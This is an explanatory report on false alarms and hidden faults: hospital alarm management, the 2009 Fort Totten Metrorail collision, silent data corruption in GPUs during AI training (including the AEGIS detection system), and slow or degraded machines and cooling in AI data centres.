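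Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies published from 2021 to 2025, most of them on intensive care. In one study, staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15 per cent, which cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43 per cent. Other teams had fewer technical alarms after nurses prepared patients' skin better and replaced electrodes regularly. But in one unit, total alarms rose after staff set limits for individual patients, and an earlier meta-analysis cited in the review found only a small overall effect on alarm frequency.

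It is much less clear whether patients benefit. Ferreira and colleagues found that the studies rarely measured patient outcomes and included no large randomised trials across several hospitals. Another 2026 review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, also found limited direct evidence of better surveillance or patient safety. Newer studies have not yet filled this gap:

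- *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* reports improvements among anaesthesia staff at one hospital, but its authors say that future work needs to include patient outcomes.
- Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, compared 62 intensive care nurses who received a reminder with 53 who did not. The study was not randomised, and it aimed to improve alarm handling and fatigue.
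- A randomised trial listed in ISRCTN's *Does eliminating alarm noise cacophony for intensive care staff and patients* sends alarms to staff through bone-conduction headsets. It measures patients' delirium as well as staff burnout, but the registry entry has no results.
- In Rotterdam, *The Silent ICU* describes a project that sends alarms only to nurses' pagers and compares patient outcomes before and after the change. Other changes in the unit over the same period could also affect that comparison.

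Trials of patient outcomes have to be large because serious harm from a missed alarm is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of patients suffer such harm and better alarms would halve that. By the sample-size formula used earlier for Anthropic's evaluations, a trial would need about 3,700 patients in each group to detect the difference. A full 24-bed unit with an average stay of four days treats about 2,200 patients a year, so it would take more than three years to fill both groups. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that reducing alarms has no benefit. But a hospital that has cut its alarms by 43 per cent doesn't yet know whether it has made patients safer, and some of the alarms it removed may have been useful.

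### The Fort Totten collision

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metrorail train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, and emergency services took 52 to hospital. *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the control centre handled alarms from the train-detection equipment.

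Metrorail had about 3,000 track circuits, each covering one block of track. A transmitter at one end of the block sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats the block as occupied when the receiver gets nothing. This is safe if the transmitter fails, but not if the receiver picks up a false signal.

This happened on circuit B2-304. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) explains that the circuit's electronics produced a stray signal, which travelled through the equipment racks to the receiver and mimicked the real one. The circuit reported an empty block while train 214 was in it. Train 214 stopped because it no longer received speed commands, and the control system kept commanding train 112 to proceed until the two collided. B2-304 had missed almost every train since June 17, when a crew replaced one of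 its parts. Earlier trains were presumably moving fast enough to coast into the next block.

Separate software tracked trains on the control centre's screens and raised an alarm if a circuit's report did not fit the movement of trains around it. Each week it raised about 5,000 "failed-occupied" alarms, for blocks that seemed to contain a train when none was there, and another 3,000 "failed-vacant" alarms, for blocks that seemed empty when a train should have been there. About 100 circuits produced most of both kinds. Together they averaged one alarm every 76 seconds. Even if the alarms were split equally between the three control consoles, each console would receive about 380 a day, more than twice the benchmark of 150.

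The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which ran the system, classed both kinds of alarm as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. A second filter removed "ghost trains", images that appeared on the screen when a faulty circuit flickered between occupied and vacant. If every block under a train's image stayed vacant for 30 seconds, the software removed the image without an alarm. It created and deleted more than 1,000 ghost trains a week. The same rule would also remove the image of a real train that had stopped on a circuit unable to detect it.

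The software's rules should have triggered a failed-vacant alarm for most trains that crossed block B2-304, because the blocks on either side detected the train and B2-304 did not. Each alarm would have looked like the other 3,000 that week and disappeared after a minute.

Removing the filters would not have been a good solution, because 1,000 extra alarms a week for vanished trains would have given the controllers even more reason to ignore the real one. They might also have had too little time to stop train 112. The mistake was to treat the alarms only as messages to controllers. A controller can learn almost nothing from a single failed-vacant alarm, but repeated alarms from a previously reliable circuit would show a maintenance engineer that it may have stopped detecting trains.

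The filters did not remove the data needed for that check. The software saved every change in a circuit's status, and investigators used these records to establish that B2-304 had been failing for five days. WMATA also had a "loss-of-shunt" tool, a program that searched the stored data for circuits behaving abnormally, but nobody had used the records or the tool to find the fault and take the circuit out of service.

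The NTSB named the circuit's failure and WMATA's failure to adopt a better test throughout the system as the probable cause, not the alarm filters. It listed poor monitoring of the train control system as a contributing factor. After two near-collisions in 2005, WMATA had learned that a faulty circuit could detect a metal bridge placed across the rails at either end of the block but miss one in the middle, so it issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle. None of the six maintenance staff whom investigators interviewed knew of the bulletin, and B2-304 consistently failed the test when investigators tried it. The old test could miss such faults, and the alarms that might have made up for this had become routine.

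### Reducing false alarms without hiding faults

Repairing the worst sources of false alarms is the safest way to reduce them, because it doesn't hide information about the rest of the equipment. At Metrorail, repairing 100 circuits, about 3 per cent of the total, would have removed more than half the 8,000 weekly alarms. Replacing electrodes in hospitals works the same way. Repairs alone may not be enough if real faults are very rare. In the table's example, removing half the false alarms raises the PPV only from 1 to 2 per cent.

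A second test can reduce false alarms much further. If an independent test with the same accuracy checks each of the 10,098 alarms, it confirms 98 real faults and 100 false alarms, so about half the remaining alarms are real. The second test also misses one real fault. This two-step method also suits searches for silent computing errors in AI chips. But if the second test repeats 30 per cent of the first test's false alarms, about 3,000 remain and the PPV is only 3 per cent.

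Another remedy is to show how likely each alarm is to be real. The display has to distinguish strong alarms from weak ones, as the monitors did for lethal heart rhythms. An average figure won't help, since the participants in the container experiment knew the average and used it to choose a strategy. Suppose a "likely" category contains 90 per cent of the table's real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones. Staff would probably take this category seriously, because it would have 89 real alarms and 100 false ones. They would probably ignore the "unlikely" category, which would have 10 real alarms out of 9,909.

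Somebody should therefore audit the alarms that staff ignore or software deletes. Random sampling works poorly for this when faults are rare. A reviewer who examines 50 alarms from the "unlikely" category has about a 5 per cent chance of finding a real fault, and would need to examine nearly 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

Counting deleted alarms by source works much better when one faulty part causes many alarms. Because 100 circuits produced most of Metrorail's alarms, the other 2,900 averaged fewer than 1.4 a week each. Suppose the software had opened a maintenance ticket whenever one of those 2,900 had ten alarms in a day, whether or not a controller had seen them. If a train passed every six minutes and each triggered a failed-vacant alarm, a circuit that had stopped detecting trains would reach that limit in an hour. Unless B2-304 was already among the 100 circuits with the most alarms,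 maintenance staff could have had a ticket for it on June 17, five days before the collision.

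## Silent computing errors in AI chips

A chip with a defective arithmetic unit may set off no alarms, unlike the faulty track circuit at Fort Totten, which set off alarms that staff could have counted. The chip gets a multiplication wrong, and the program uses the result and continues at full speed. Engineers call this silent data corruption, meaning a wrong result from hardware that reports no error. Software can do similar harm, as Anthropic's compiler and routing bugs did, but a chip defect is harder to trace because it usually affects one chip among thousands.

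### Why the chip reports nothing

Manufacturers test chips before shipping them, but rarely for more than a few minutes each. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips at Google have manufacturing defects that these tests missed. About 1,000 in a million corrupt data silently, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms. The researchers call these figures a lower bound because they count a chip only after catching it in an error.

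Many defective chips work correctly most of the time. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a slightly damaged transistor or wire can delay a signal, so that the next circuit captures the old value. Whether the delay causes an error depends on the chip's voltage, clock speed and temperature, and on the numbers it is processing.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one silent fault to the matrix multiplications of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. They repeated one multiplication 920,000 times. The right answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they ran a small training program 50 times on a faulty GPU, one run went wrong. At that rate, ten test runs would have an 18 per cent chance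 of revealing the fault.

Error-correcting codes (ECC) add check bits to the data in a chip's memory, and the usual type can correct one flipped bit and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes cannot detect errors that occur during computation. The memory derives the check bits from whatever number it receives. If the arithmetic unit sends 54 when the correct result is 50, the memory stores 54 with the check bits for 54, and every later check passes. Designers could build each arithmetic circuit twice and compare the results, but according to Mitra and colleagues this more than doubles the area and energy of the duplicated parts.

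Memory protection can fail too. Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which one bit of a stored number flipped between writing and reading without triggering the memory's error-correcting code (ECC).

The harm from a flipped bit depends on its position. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, eight bits hold the exponent, which sets its scale, and seven hold the number's digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes the number by less than 1 per cent, while flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 3.4 × 10³⁶.

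### How one bad gradient spreads

Thousands of GPUs train a large model in step. Typically, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model, called a replica, and processes different text. Each replica calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to change every weight. The system averages the gradients, and all replicas make the same change before starting the next step.

Suppose that 1,000 replicas should each calculate 0.01 for a certain weight, but one returns 10,000. The average is then about 10, a thousand times too large, and every replica applies it. The replicas remain identical, so comparing them afterwards does not reveal the error. Averaging does dilute small errors. If the faulty replica returns 0.02, the average is 0.01001, which is almost right.

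Some errors are easy to see. An invalid calculation gives the special value NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad value can reach the whole cluster and stop the run. Finding the GPU responsible may still take a long search. A wrong but ordinary number does not stop the run this way. In a 2025 engineering post, Meta warns that the effects of corrupted gradients can take weeks or months to appear, and that the run seems to make progress in the meantime.

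Engineers limit extreme gradients by clipping. If the gradient's size, called its norm, exceeds a limit, the software multiplies the whole gradient by the limit divided by the norm. With a limit of 1 and a corrupted norm of 10,000, it divides every number by 10,000, including the correct ones. Altenbernd and colleagues found that if the norm becomes infinite, the multiplier becomes zero and erases the entire gradient. The model then changes only through momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. They observed this on a single GPU and reason that in a large cluster, one faulty replica could erase the work of all the others for that step.

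### Testing chips against known answers

The most direct way to test a chip for faults is to give it calculations with known answers. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), an early paper from Meta, describes doing this whenever a machine is already out of service, or at regular intervals, such as every 15 days. Many faults depend on the input and the operating conditions, so a pass is only weak evidence that the chip is sound.

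Meta's 2025 post reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, which matches Google's estimate. It links this rate to the denser circuits of accelerators, the chips built for AI and similar work. Errors from cosmic rays, by comparison, had fallen to about one per million devices. The post doesn't give a time period or separate rates for accelerators and ordinary processors, so its figure is only a rough guide to GPUs.

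Two of Meta's testing programs cover its whole fleet, including the AI hardware. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance, such as firmware upgrades, and covers the fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal workloads and covers the fleet in days.

In 2022, Meta compared Ripple with maintenance tests on the central processors (CPUs) in its data centres, not on AI chips. Both methods could find about 70 per cent of the faulty processors, but Ripple took 15 days and maintenance tests took about six months. Maintenance tests, which run for minutes and can be more intrusive, found another 23 per cent that Ripple missed. Ripple alone found the remaining 7 per cent, using short but far more numerous tests. At the time, each machine had a maintenance test about every 180 days, so a fault that the test could reveal stayed hidden for 90 days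 on average. Testing every 45 to 60 days cuts this average to three or four weeks.

Mitra and colleagues report where Google found the defective machines on one widely used server platform.

| Stage | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests over a few days before first use | 12% |
| Tests on idle or withdrawn machines | 29% |
| Investigation of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
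| Checks built into important services | 10% |

Each stage received only the machines that earlier stages had missed, so the shares don't rank the methods. But known-answer tests found only 41 per cent of the machines, and crash records were valuable because a chip that silently corrupts data often causes visible failures too. For example, Google may suspect a processor core if at least 80 per cent of a machine's system crashes in 30 days happen on that core, with five or more crashes in at least three functions. More than 70 per cent of the cores this rule flagged did corrupt data, and fewer than 10 per cent were false alarms. Counting Metrorail's deleted alarms by circuit would have used the same principle.

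### Replay

Replay means repeating a real calculation and comparing the two results bit by bit. It covers the inputs the chip processes in real use, which no fixed set of tests can do. The software must perform operations in the same order both times, because adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

Repeating every computation to check for errors would double the cost of training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding one shadow replica that repeats the work of a different replica at each step. With 100 replicas, this requires about 1 per cent more hardware and checks each replica once every 100 steps. The method has only a 1 per cent chance of catching an isolated error, but it has many chances to catch a chip that keeps making errors.

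Checking a small sample of a defective chip's work may not reveal the defect quickly, because the chip may rarely err. When Google checked 1 per cent of the running time of thousands of training jobs, the median defective accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one per 45 days of checking. If engineers check only 1 per cent of that chip's work, they will take more than twelve years on average to catch an error. Sampling will therefore mostly find the chips that err most often. Yet a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with ten typical defective ones would produce a wrong output every four or five days.

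Replay on the same chip also misses an error if the chip makes exactly the same mistake twice. Mitra and colleagues argue that this is not a major concern, because a complex chip's internal state differs between runs. *ITHICA* (2026) supports this with tests on defective CPUs, in which the most harmful defects gave inconsistent errors. All the GPU incidents that Lei and colleagues studied were inconsistent too, but this is partly because their comparison would have missed two identical wrong results. Replaying the work on a different chip catches errors that the first chip repeats, but it requires moving the data.

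### Checksums

A checksum is much cheaper than a full replay because it tests a property that the right answer must have. For a matrix product AB, engineers can use the identity

(AB)1 = A(B1),

where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by this column adds up each of its rows. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The other route starts with the row sums of B, 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, so the two routes agree. If the chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the mismatch also identifies the row.

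The reduction in computation grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but computing A(B1) takes only 17 million. The check misses errors that cancel within a row, such as +4 and −4. It also can't detect errors that were in B before the multiplication began, because both calculations use the same B.

A more practical problem is that rounding in low-precision formats can cause false alarms. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. If A is multiplied by seven, the second row of AB should be (301, 350), but a healthy chip stores 301 as 300, so the row adds up to 650. Multiplying the second row of A by the row sums of B gives 21 × 11 + 28 × 15 = 651. A strict limit would flag this difference of 1 as an error, but a looser limit would miss real errors of the same size.

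Rounding errors build up in larger matrices. The usual formula for the limit is valid only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the format's rounding unit, is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, Ma and colleagues calculate this product as 0.0005 in float32 and 32 in bfloat16. When they used the check in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the checksum before rounding. GPUs add up the products in float32 and round only the final result to bfloat16, so in the example the chip briefly holds the exact 301, and a checksum taken then gives 651 on both routes. In tests with artificial errors, this version caught nearly all errors of a size that the bfloat16 version missed completely. The bfloat16 version did as well only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

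Even a precise checksum covers only the operations engineers attach it to. Ma and colleagues ran float32 checksums on machines known to be faulty, and only one machine set off frequent alarms. On the others, the errors may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications or been too small to trigger an alarm. Running the checks may also have reduced the load on the chips and therefore the number of errors.

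### AEGIS

Lei and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University presented AEGIS in July 2026. The system applies the two-step method for rare faults, using a low-overhead sensor followed by exact verification.

The sensor uses three kinds of check. The first is the float32 checksum. The second applies to attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words using weights that add up to 1. Because the weights add up to 1, two sets of gradients in the calculation must have equal column totals, which are easy to compare. The third check covers intermediate results that the training software discards to save memory and calculates again later. AEGIS reduces each version to a short fingerprint and compares the two.

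If the two fingerprints differ, one of the two calculations went wrong. Because a suspicious checksum doesn't prove an error, AEGIS saves the numbers needed to repeat that small part of the calculation. It repeats the calculation while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs, and reports an error only if the results are not identical.

The checksum limit adjusts automatically. For example, it doubles after a suspicious result and falls again after a quiet period, which keeps the number of replays manageable. As with any moving baseline, a persistent fault could in principle raise the limit meant to catch it. AEGIS therefore also compares each GPU's checksum differences with those of GPUs doing the same operation, and issues a separate warning if one GPU's differences are far from the others'.

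ByteDance ran AEGIS on its own training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three showed up as training failures. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed for some time without it. Fingerprints found 12 of the 18, and checksums and their warnings found six.

ByteDance kept the overhead to 0.86 per cent by running the checksums on only a sample of operations. With every checksum switched on, the overhead averaged 2.35 per cent in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. At 0.86 per cent, the whole deployment used about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 17,000 per incident, which is less than two hours on a 10,000-GPU cluster. AEGIS therefore saves compute overall if an undetected incident wastes more than that on average.

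One incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours is about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as staff removed the faulty GPUs. If the halves had equal GPU-hours, the interval on 10,000 GPUs grew from under six days to about 15. These counts are small, and a constant rate would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

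Other companies' figures are similar. Ma and colleagues cite a Google estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini, and a Meta report of six interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs. Meta counted only interruptions, so the true number of errors was probably higher.

Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines that had already corrupted data. The manufacturer's offline tests, which take hours, caught two of them, and AEGIS caught all eight over ten training runs each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the offline tests, because all eight machines had passed offline screening before they entered service. Lei and colleagues cite another report in which such tests caught about 70 per cent of faulty machines. The AEGIS result also provides little evidence about what AEGIS misses if AEGIS originally found most of the eight machines.

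The separate comparison between GPUs produced 21 warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with faults that staff could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over a month, and offline tests could not reproduce its fault. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and were probably false alarms. The paper does not explain the remaining one. Between 52 and 81 per cent of the warnings were therefore real, a high share for such a rare fault. The range depends mainly on whether the six warnings from the single GPU were real.

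Taking a faulty GPU out of service matters because the fault tends to come back. Every incident AEGIS detected could be reproduced on the same GPU, after anywhere from seconds to days. One GPU passed all offline tests after a restart, then corrupted data again a month later. AEGIS also caught a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory, which a test of the chip alone would have missed.

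### When corruption is harmless

Many silent errors have no measurable effect on the finished model. Ma and colleagues paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks with a healthy machine, then trained identical models on both with the same data. The worst machine's gradients were never off by more than 5.1 per cent, and when the models were trained from scratch, their loss (a measure of prediction error) looked the same on both machines.

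The weights nevertheless drifted apart, and at similar speeds on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a silent error mainly pushes training onto a different path, after which the gap widens by itself. The new path isn't necessarily worse. When they fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most results were about as accurate as on the healthy machine. The model's answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently.

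On one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model's accuracy on one task fell to zero, compared with 91 per cent on the healthy machine. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but earlier in the run, and they recovered.

Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits to measure how much the frequency of errors matters. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on one GPU and corrupted its matrix multiplications. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect, and most of the damage came from errors in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. The table shows their smallest model's loss after 1,000 steps with errors of this harmful kind.

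| Steps with an error | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Errors in one step per 1,000 were harmless because the model had time to recover between them. Real incidents seem much rarer. If a step takes ten seconds, one incident every eight days is about one per 70,000 steps. But a faulty GPU that goes undetected may produce another error within seconds. In one ByteDance run on about 10,000 GPUs, an incident made the loss and the gradients jump.

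Altenbernd and colleagues also tried a remedy that repeats a training step whenever the size of the weight updates changes abruptly. It added about 1 per cent to the running time and brought the loss back to normal. However, they switched off the artificial fault during the repeat, and a fault in a defective chip may persist.

Tyagi and colleagues instead simulated lasting defects, using error patterns derived from the design of Nvidia's H100 GPU. They trained small models 7,664 times on 16 GPUs. Between 57 and 76 per cent of the runs ended with normal prediction quality, and errors in up to 1 per cent of steps did not measurably reduce it. Some models with nearly normal prediction quality still did worse on tests of reading and reasoning, so whether an error counts as harmless depends on what the researchers measure.

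The loss can also be a misleading alarm signal. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of small models and found that many errors had a large immediate effect on the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the attention calculations, which determine how much weight each word gets, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest lasting change. An alarm based on the loss would therefore tend to miss these lasting errors while catching those whose effects fade.

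This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues, who found that errors in the forward pass, where these calculations take place, did little harm. The difference may come from the size of the faults, since Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time. All of these experiments used models much smaller than those in the ByteDance runs.

### Errors that nobody finds

To look for errors that AEGIS had missed, ByteDance repeated whole training jobs and investigated unexplained failures. It found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that there may be others.

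The overlap between two detection methods gives a rough estimate of how many faults both miss. In Meta's 2022 figures, maintenance tests found 70 of every 77 faulty processors that Ripple could find, or 91 per cent. If they also found 91 per cent of those that Ripple missed, the 23 that only they found came from a group of about 25, and both methods missed about two faulty processors for every 100 found. This estimate assumes that the two methods miss faults independently. Both use calculations with known answers, so both could miss a defect that appears only with unusual inputs, and the true number is probably higher.

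Detections can fall even when many faulty chips remain. Mitra and colleagues describe tests that seemed thorough because they were finding fewer faulty chips, until further testing revealed many more. The drop from 13 incidents to five at ByteDance could mean that few faulty GPUs remained, or that AEGIS had already found most of those it could detect.

Measuring a chip can also change how often it errs. Ma and colleagues found that one machine made very few errors over 4,000 steps when they compared results within every step, but its gradients were wrong every time when they compared only once per step. They suggest that the more frequent comparisons left the chips less busy, so the conditions that trigger the fault arose less often.

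A company could estimate the number of missed errors by replaying a random sample of all its work on different chips. If N GPU-hours of replay produce no mismatches, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/N per GPU-hour, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that missed errors are no more common than the ones AEGIS found, ByteDance would need almost 6 million GPU-hours of replay with no mismatches, which would take more than three weeks on 10,000 GPUs.

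## Slow machines, power and cooling in AI data centres

A defective machine may also return correct results too slowly. Neither replaying its work nor monitoring its heartbeats reveals the fault, because the results match and the heartbeats arrive on time. In a large training run, one such machine can waste as much computing as losing hundreds of healthy ones. The cause may lie in the chip, the software, or the power and cooling.

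### Gray failure

Cloud engineers call this kind of fault a gray failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a fault in which at least one user of a system, either a person or another program, finds the system unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy. FirstEnergy's restarted alarm program fits the definition because the diagnostics showed it running while the operators received no alarms.

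The examples in the paper come from Microsoft's Azure cloud. In one, a fault such as a driver bug disrupted the network connections of virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. The monitor still received the machines' heartbeats by a local route through the host computer, so it did nothing until a customer complained. In another, a storage server was short of space, but a bug kept the storage manager from detecting this, so it kept sending the server new data. The server crashed, restarted, looked healthy and received more data. When the monitor eventually removed it, the extra load pushed other servers into the same cycle.

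As with paired sensors, redundancy can hide gray failures until too few healthy parts are left. More redundancy can even make matters worse if a request has to wait for many replies. Suppose a request sends *m* messages, each through one of *n* switches chosen at random. The chance that it uses a particular switch is

1 − [(n − 1)/n]^m.

If a request sends 20 messages, each through one of four switches chosen at random, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one passes through a given switch, so one slow switch delays almost every request. If each switch has a 1 per cent chance of being slow, about 4 per cent of requests are late with four switches and about 7 per cent with eight.

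### The pace of the slowest worker

Synchronised training has the same weakness, because the GPUs must combine their gradients before any of them can start the next step. Suppose each of 10,000 GPUs normally needs 10 seconds to compute its part of a step. If one slows to 11 seconds, the other 9,999 wait for it and every step takes a second longer. The run loses 9.1 per cent of its throughput, about what 900 GPUs contribute. The mean computing time rises by only 0.001 per cent, from 10 seconds to 10.0001, which no alarm on the fleet's average would detect.

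Short pauses can add up in a similar way. Programs sometimes stop briefly for garbage collection, which frees memory they no longer need. If each of 1,000 workers pauses at random in one step out of 1,000, 63 per cent of steps contain at least one pause. If they all paused in the same steps, only 0.1 per cent of steps would be slow.

A training run can also continue without waiting for its slowest workers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes schemes that update the model when, say, 90 per cent of the replicas have returned their results, and add the late results to the next batch. But *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that few companies drop or delay updates, because doing so might make the model less accurate.

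### How often training slows down

Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. For a sample of steps, the company's software had recorded when every major operation started and finished. The researchers replaced these times with typical values for the same operation to simulate how long the job would have taken if no worker had lagged. If the real job takes S times as long as the simulated one, the fraction of GPU time wasted is 1 − 1/S.

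By this measure, 42.5 per cent of jobs ran at least 10 per cent slower than they should have. Slow workers wasted 10.4 per cent of the GPU-hours in the sample, and about one job in a hundred lost at least 45 per cent of its GPU-hours.

Faulty machines were rarely the main cause, accounting for more than half of the delay in only 1.7 per cent of the slowed jobs. More often, engineers had divided the work unevenly. In pipeline training, each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers, and the last group also has to calculate the loss. This extra work caused most of the delay in 39 per cent of jobs. Text of uneven length slowed another large set of jobs, because part of the computation grows with the square of the length. One passage of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much of this computation as 32 passages of 1,000 tokens, although the total length is the same.

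Jobs slowed by a faulty machine, however, took about three times as long as they should have, so they wasted two-thirds of their GPU time. The average slowed job took 1.28 times as long.

The mix of causes probably differs between clusters. Lin and colleagues found that slow computation mattered more than slow communication, contrary to an earlier study, which they attribute to ByteDance's ample network capacity. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a 504-GPU cluster, cites research in which 59 per cent of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow workers and finished about 35 per cent late on average.

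*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another ByteDance paper, reports a much lower figure. Of the incidents it counted in 778,135 training jobs over three months, only 442, or 0.8 per cent, were declines in efficiency. The two papers cover different jobs and count different things. A job that is slow from its first step has no earlier speed to decline from, so a monitor that detects declines will not count it.

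### Comparison with peers

A drop in training speed does not show which machine is responsible because, as Wan and colleagues explain, all the machines slow down together and their network and storage traffic falls at the same time. To find the slow machine, the monitor has to measure how long each GPU spends on its own work, excluding time spent waiting, and compare that time across GPUs that have the same work to do.

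Raw communication times can make a healthy machine look slow. Suppose GPU A is ready to exchange gradients immediately, GPU B is ready three seconds later, and the exchange then takes one second. If the software times each GPU from the moment that GPU is ready, it records four seconds for A and one for B, even though B caused the delay. Lin and colleagues start the clock when the last participant is ready, which gives one second for both. B's delay then appears in its computing time.

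With the right measurement, statistical noise is a minor problem. If a GPU's computing time normally varies by 1 per cent from step to step, its average over 100 steps varies by only 0.1 per cent, so a lasting slowdown of 1 per cent is easy to detect. Lin and colleagues also found that most steps in a slowed job were slow by about the same amount, so checking a few steps is enough.

When training slows, ByteRobust, the system Wan and colleagues describe, compares stack traces from different machines. A stack trace records the functions a program is executing. ByteRobust treats the most common pattern as healthy and flags the group of machines with the most outliers. It does this five times, ten seconds apart, then removes the group it flagged most often. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, a group may contain eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty.

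ByteRobust therefore removes six or seven healthy machines for each real fault. These false alarms do little harm, although the rate would be poor for most alarms. Suppose one slow machine delays the whole job by 10 per cent, and removing its group stops all 9,600 GPUs for ten minutes. The stop loses 1,600 GPU-hours. The slowdown wastes about 870 GPU-hours every hour, so removing the group makes up for the lost time in less than two hours. Engineers can test the removed machines afterwards and return the healthy ones.

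*Guard* (2026) reports that standard network and stress tests often miss slow machines. It describes a system for large training clusters that combines live monitoring with separate tests of machines taken out of service. According to the paper, the system reduced the variation in performance between runs from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

### When all the peers degrade

Comparing machines with their peers does not work when all or most of them slow down together. If warm coolant slows every GPU in a cluster by 10 per cent, no GPU differs from the rest. If it slows 60 out of 100 machines, the degraded speed becomes typical, and the 40 healthy machines look unusually fast. Lack of power can have the same effect. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018), a study of 101 reports of hardware that kept running but lost speed, includes processors that ran at half speed because they lacked power.

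Maintenance can also slow many machines at once. Wan and colleagues traced one drop in efficiency to a diagnostic tool that had removed a setting fixing the GPUs' clock speed, which made the GPUs run more slowly. If technicians had run the tool on the whole cluster, comparing the machines would not have revealed the problem.

A fixed reference solves this, as it did for the pump. Engineers can time a standard calculation on each machine when it is new and repeat it later. They can also compare training speed over time if they record it. In the 504-GPU cluster, the software did not record the speed of each step, so operators found slow machines only when they noticed that one session had run more slowly than another.

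Changes to the training code make such comparisons harder. Software improvements raised efficiency by 25 per cent during one long ByteDance job and by 58 per cent during another. If new code makes training 10 per cent faster in the same week that a cooling fault makes it 5 per cent slower, the chart shows a gain of 4.5 per cent. Engineers will probably be pleased with the gain, and they will find the fault only if they also rerun the old calculation.

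### Slow faults in power and cooling

A GPU that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, so a cooling fault may first appear as slow training. ByteRobust detects an overheated GPU within ten seconds and checks whether training has slowed at the same time. By the time a GPU overheats, however, the cooling system may have been losing spare capacity for months.

The table lists common slow faults. It is based on how the equipment works, not on failure records from AI data centres.

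| Slow fault | Measurement that shows it | What hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Pump wears | Pump speed needed for a given flow | Controller raises the speed |
| Filter clogs | Pressure drop, adjusted for flow | Controller raises the pump speed |
| Deposits coat the heat exchanger | Temperature gap between the two streams at a known load | Valve lets in more cold water |
| Pipes corrode | Acidity and dissolved metal in coolant samples | Routine filter changes remove the debris |
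| Bacteria grow | Bacterial counts, and inspection of surfaces | Chemicals clear the water but leave a film on the pipes |
| Coolant leaks slowly | Volume of coolant added | Automatic top-up restores the pressure |
| Leak sensor dies | Test with water | A dead sensor may look the same as a dry floor |
| Backup battery loses capacity | Timed discharge under load | Charger keeps the voltage normal |
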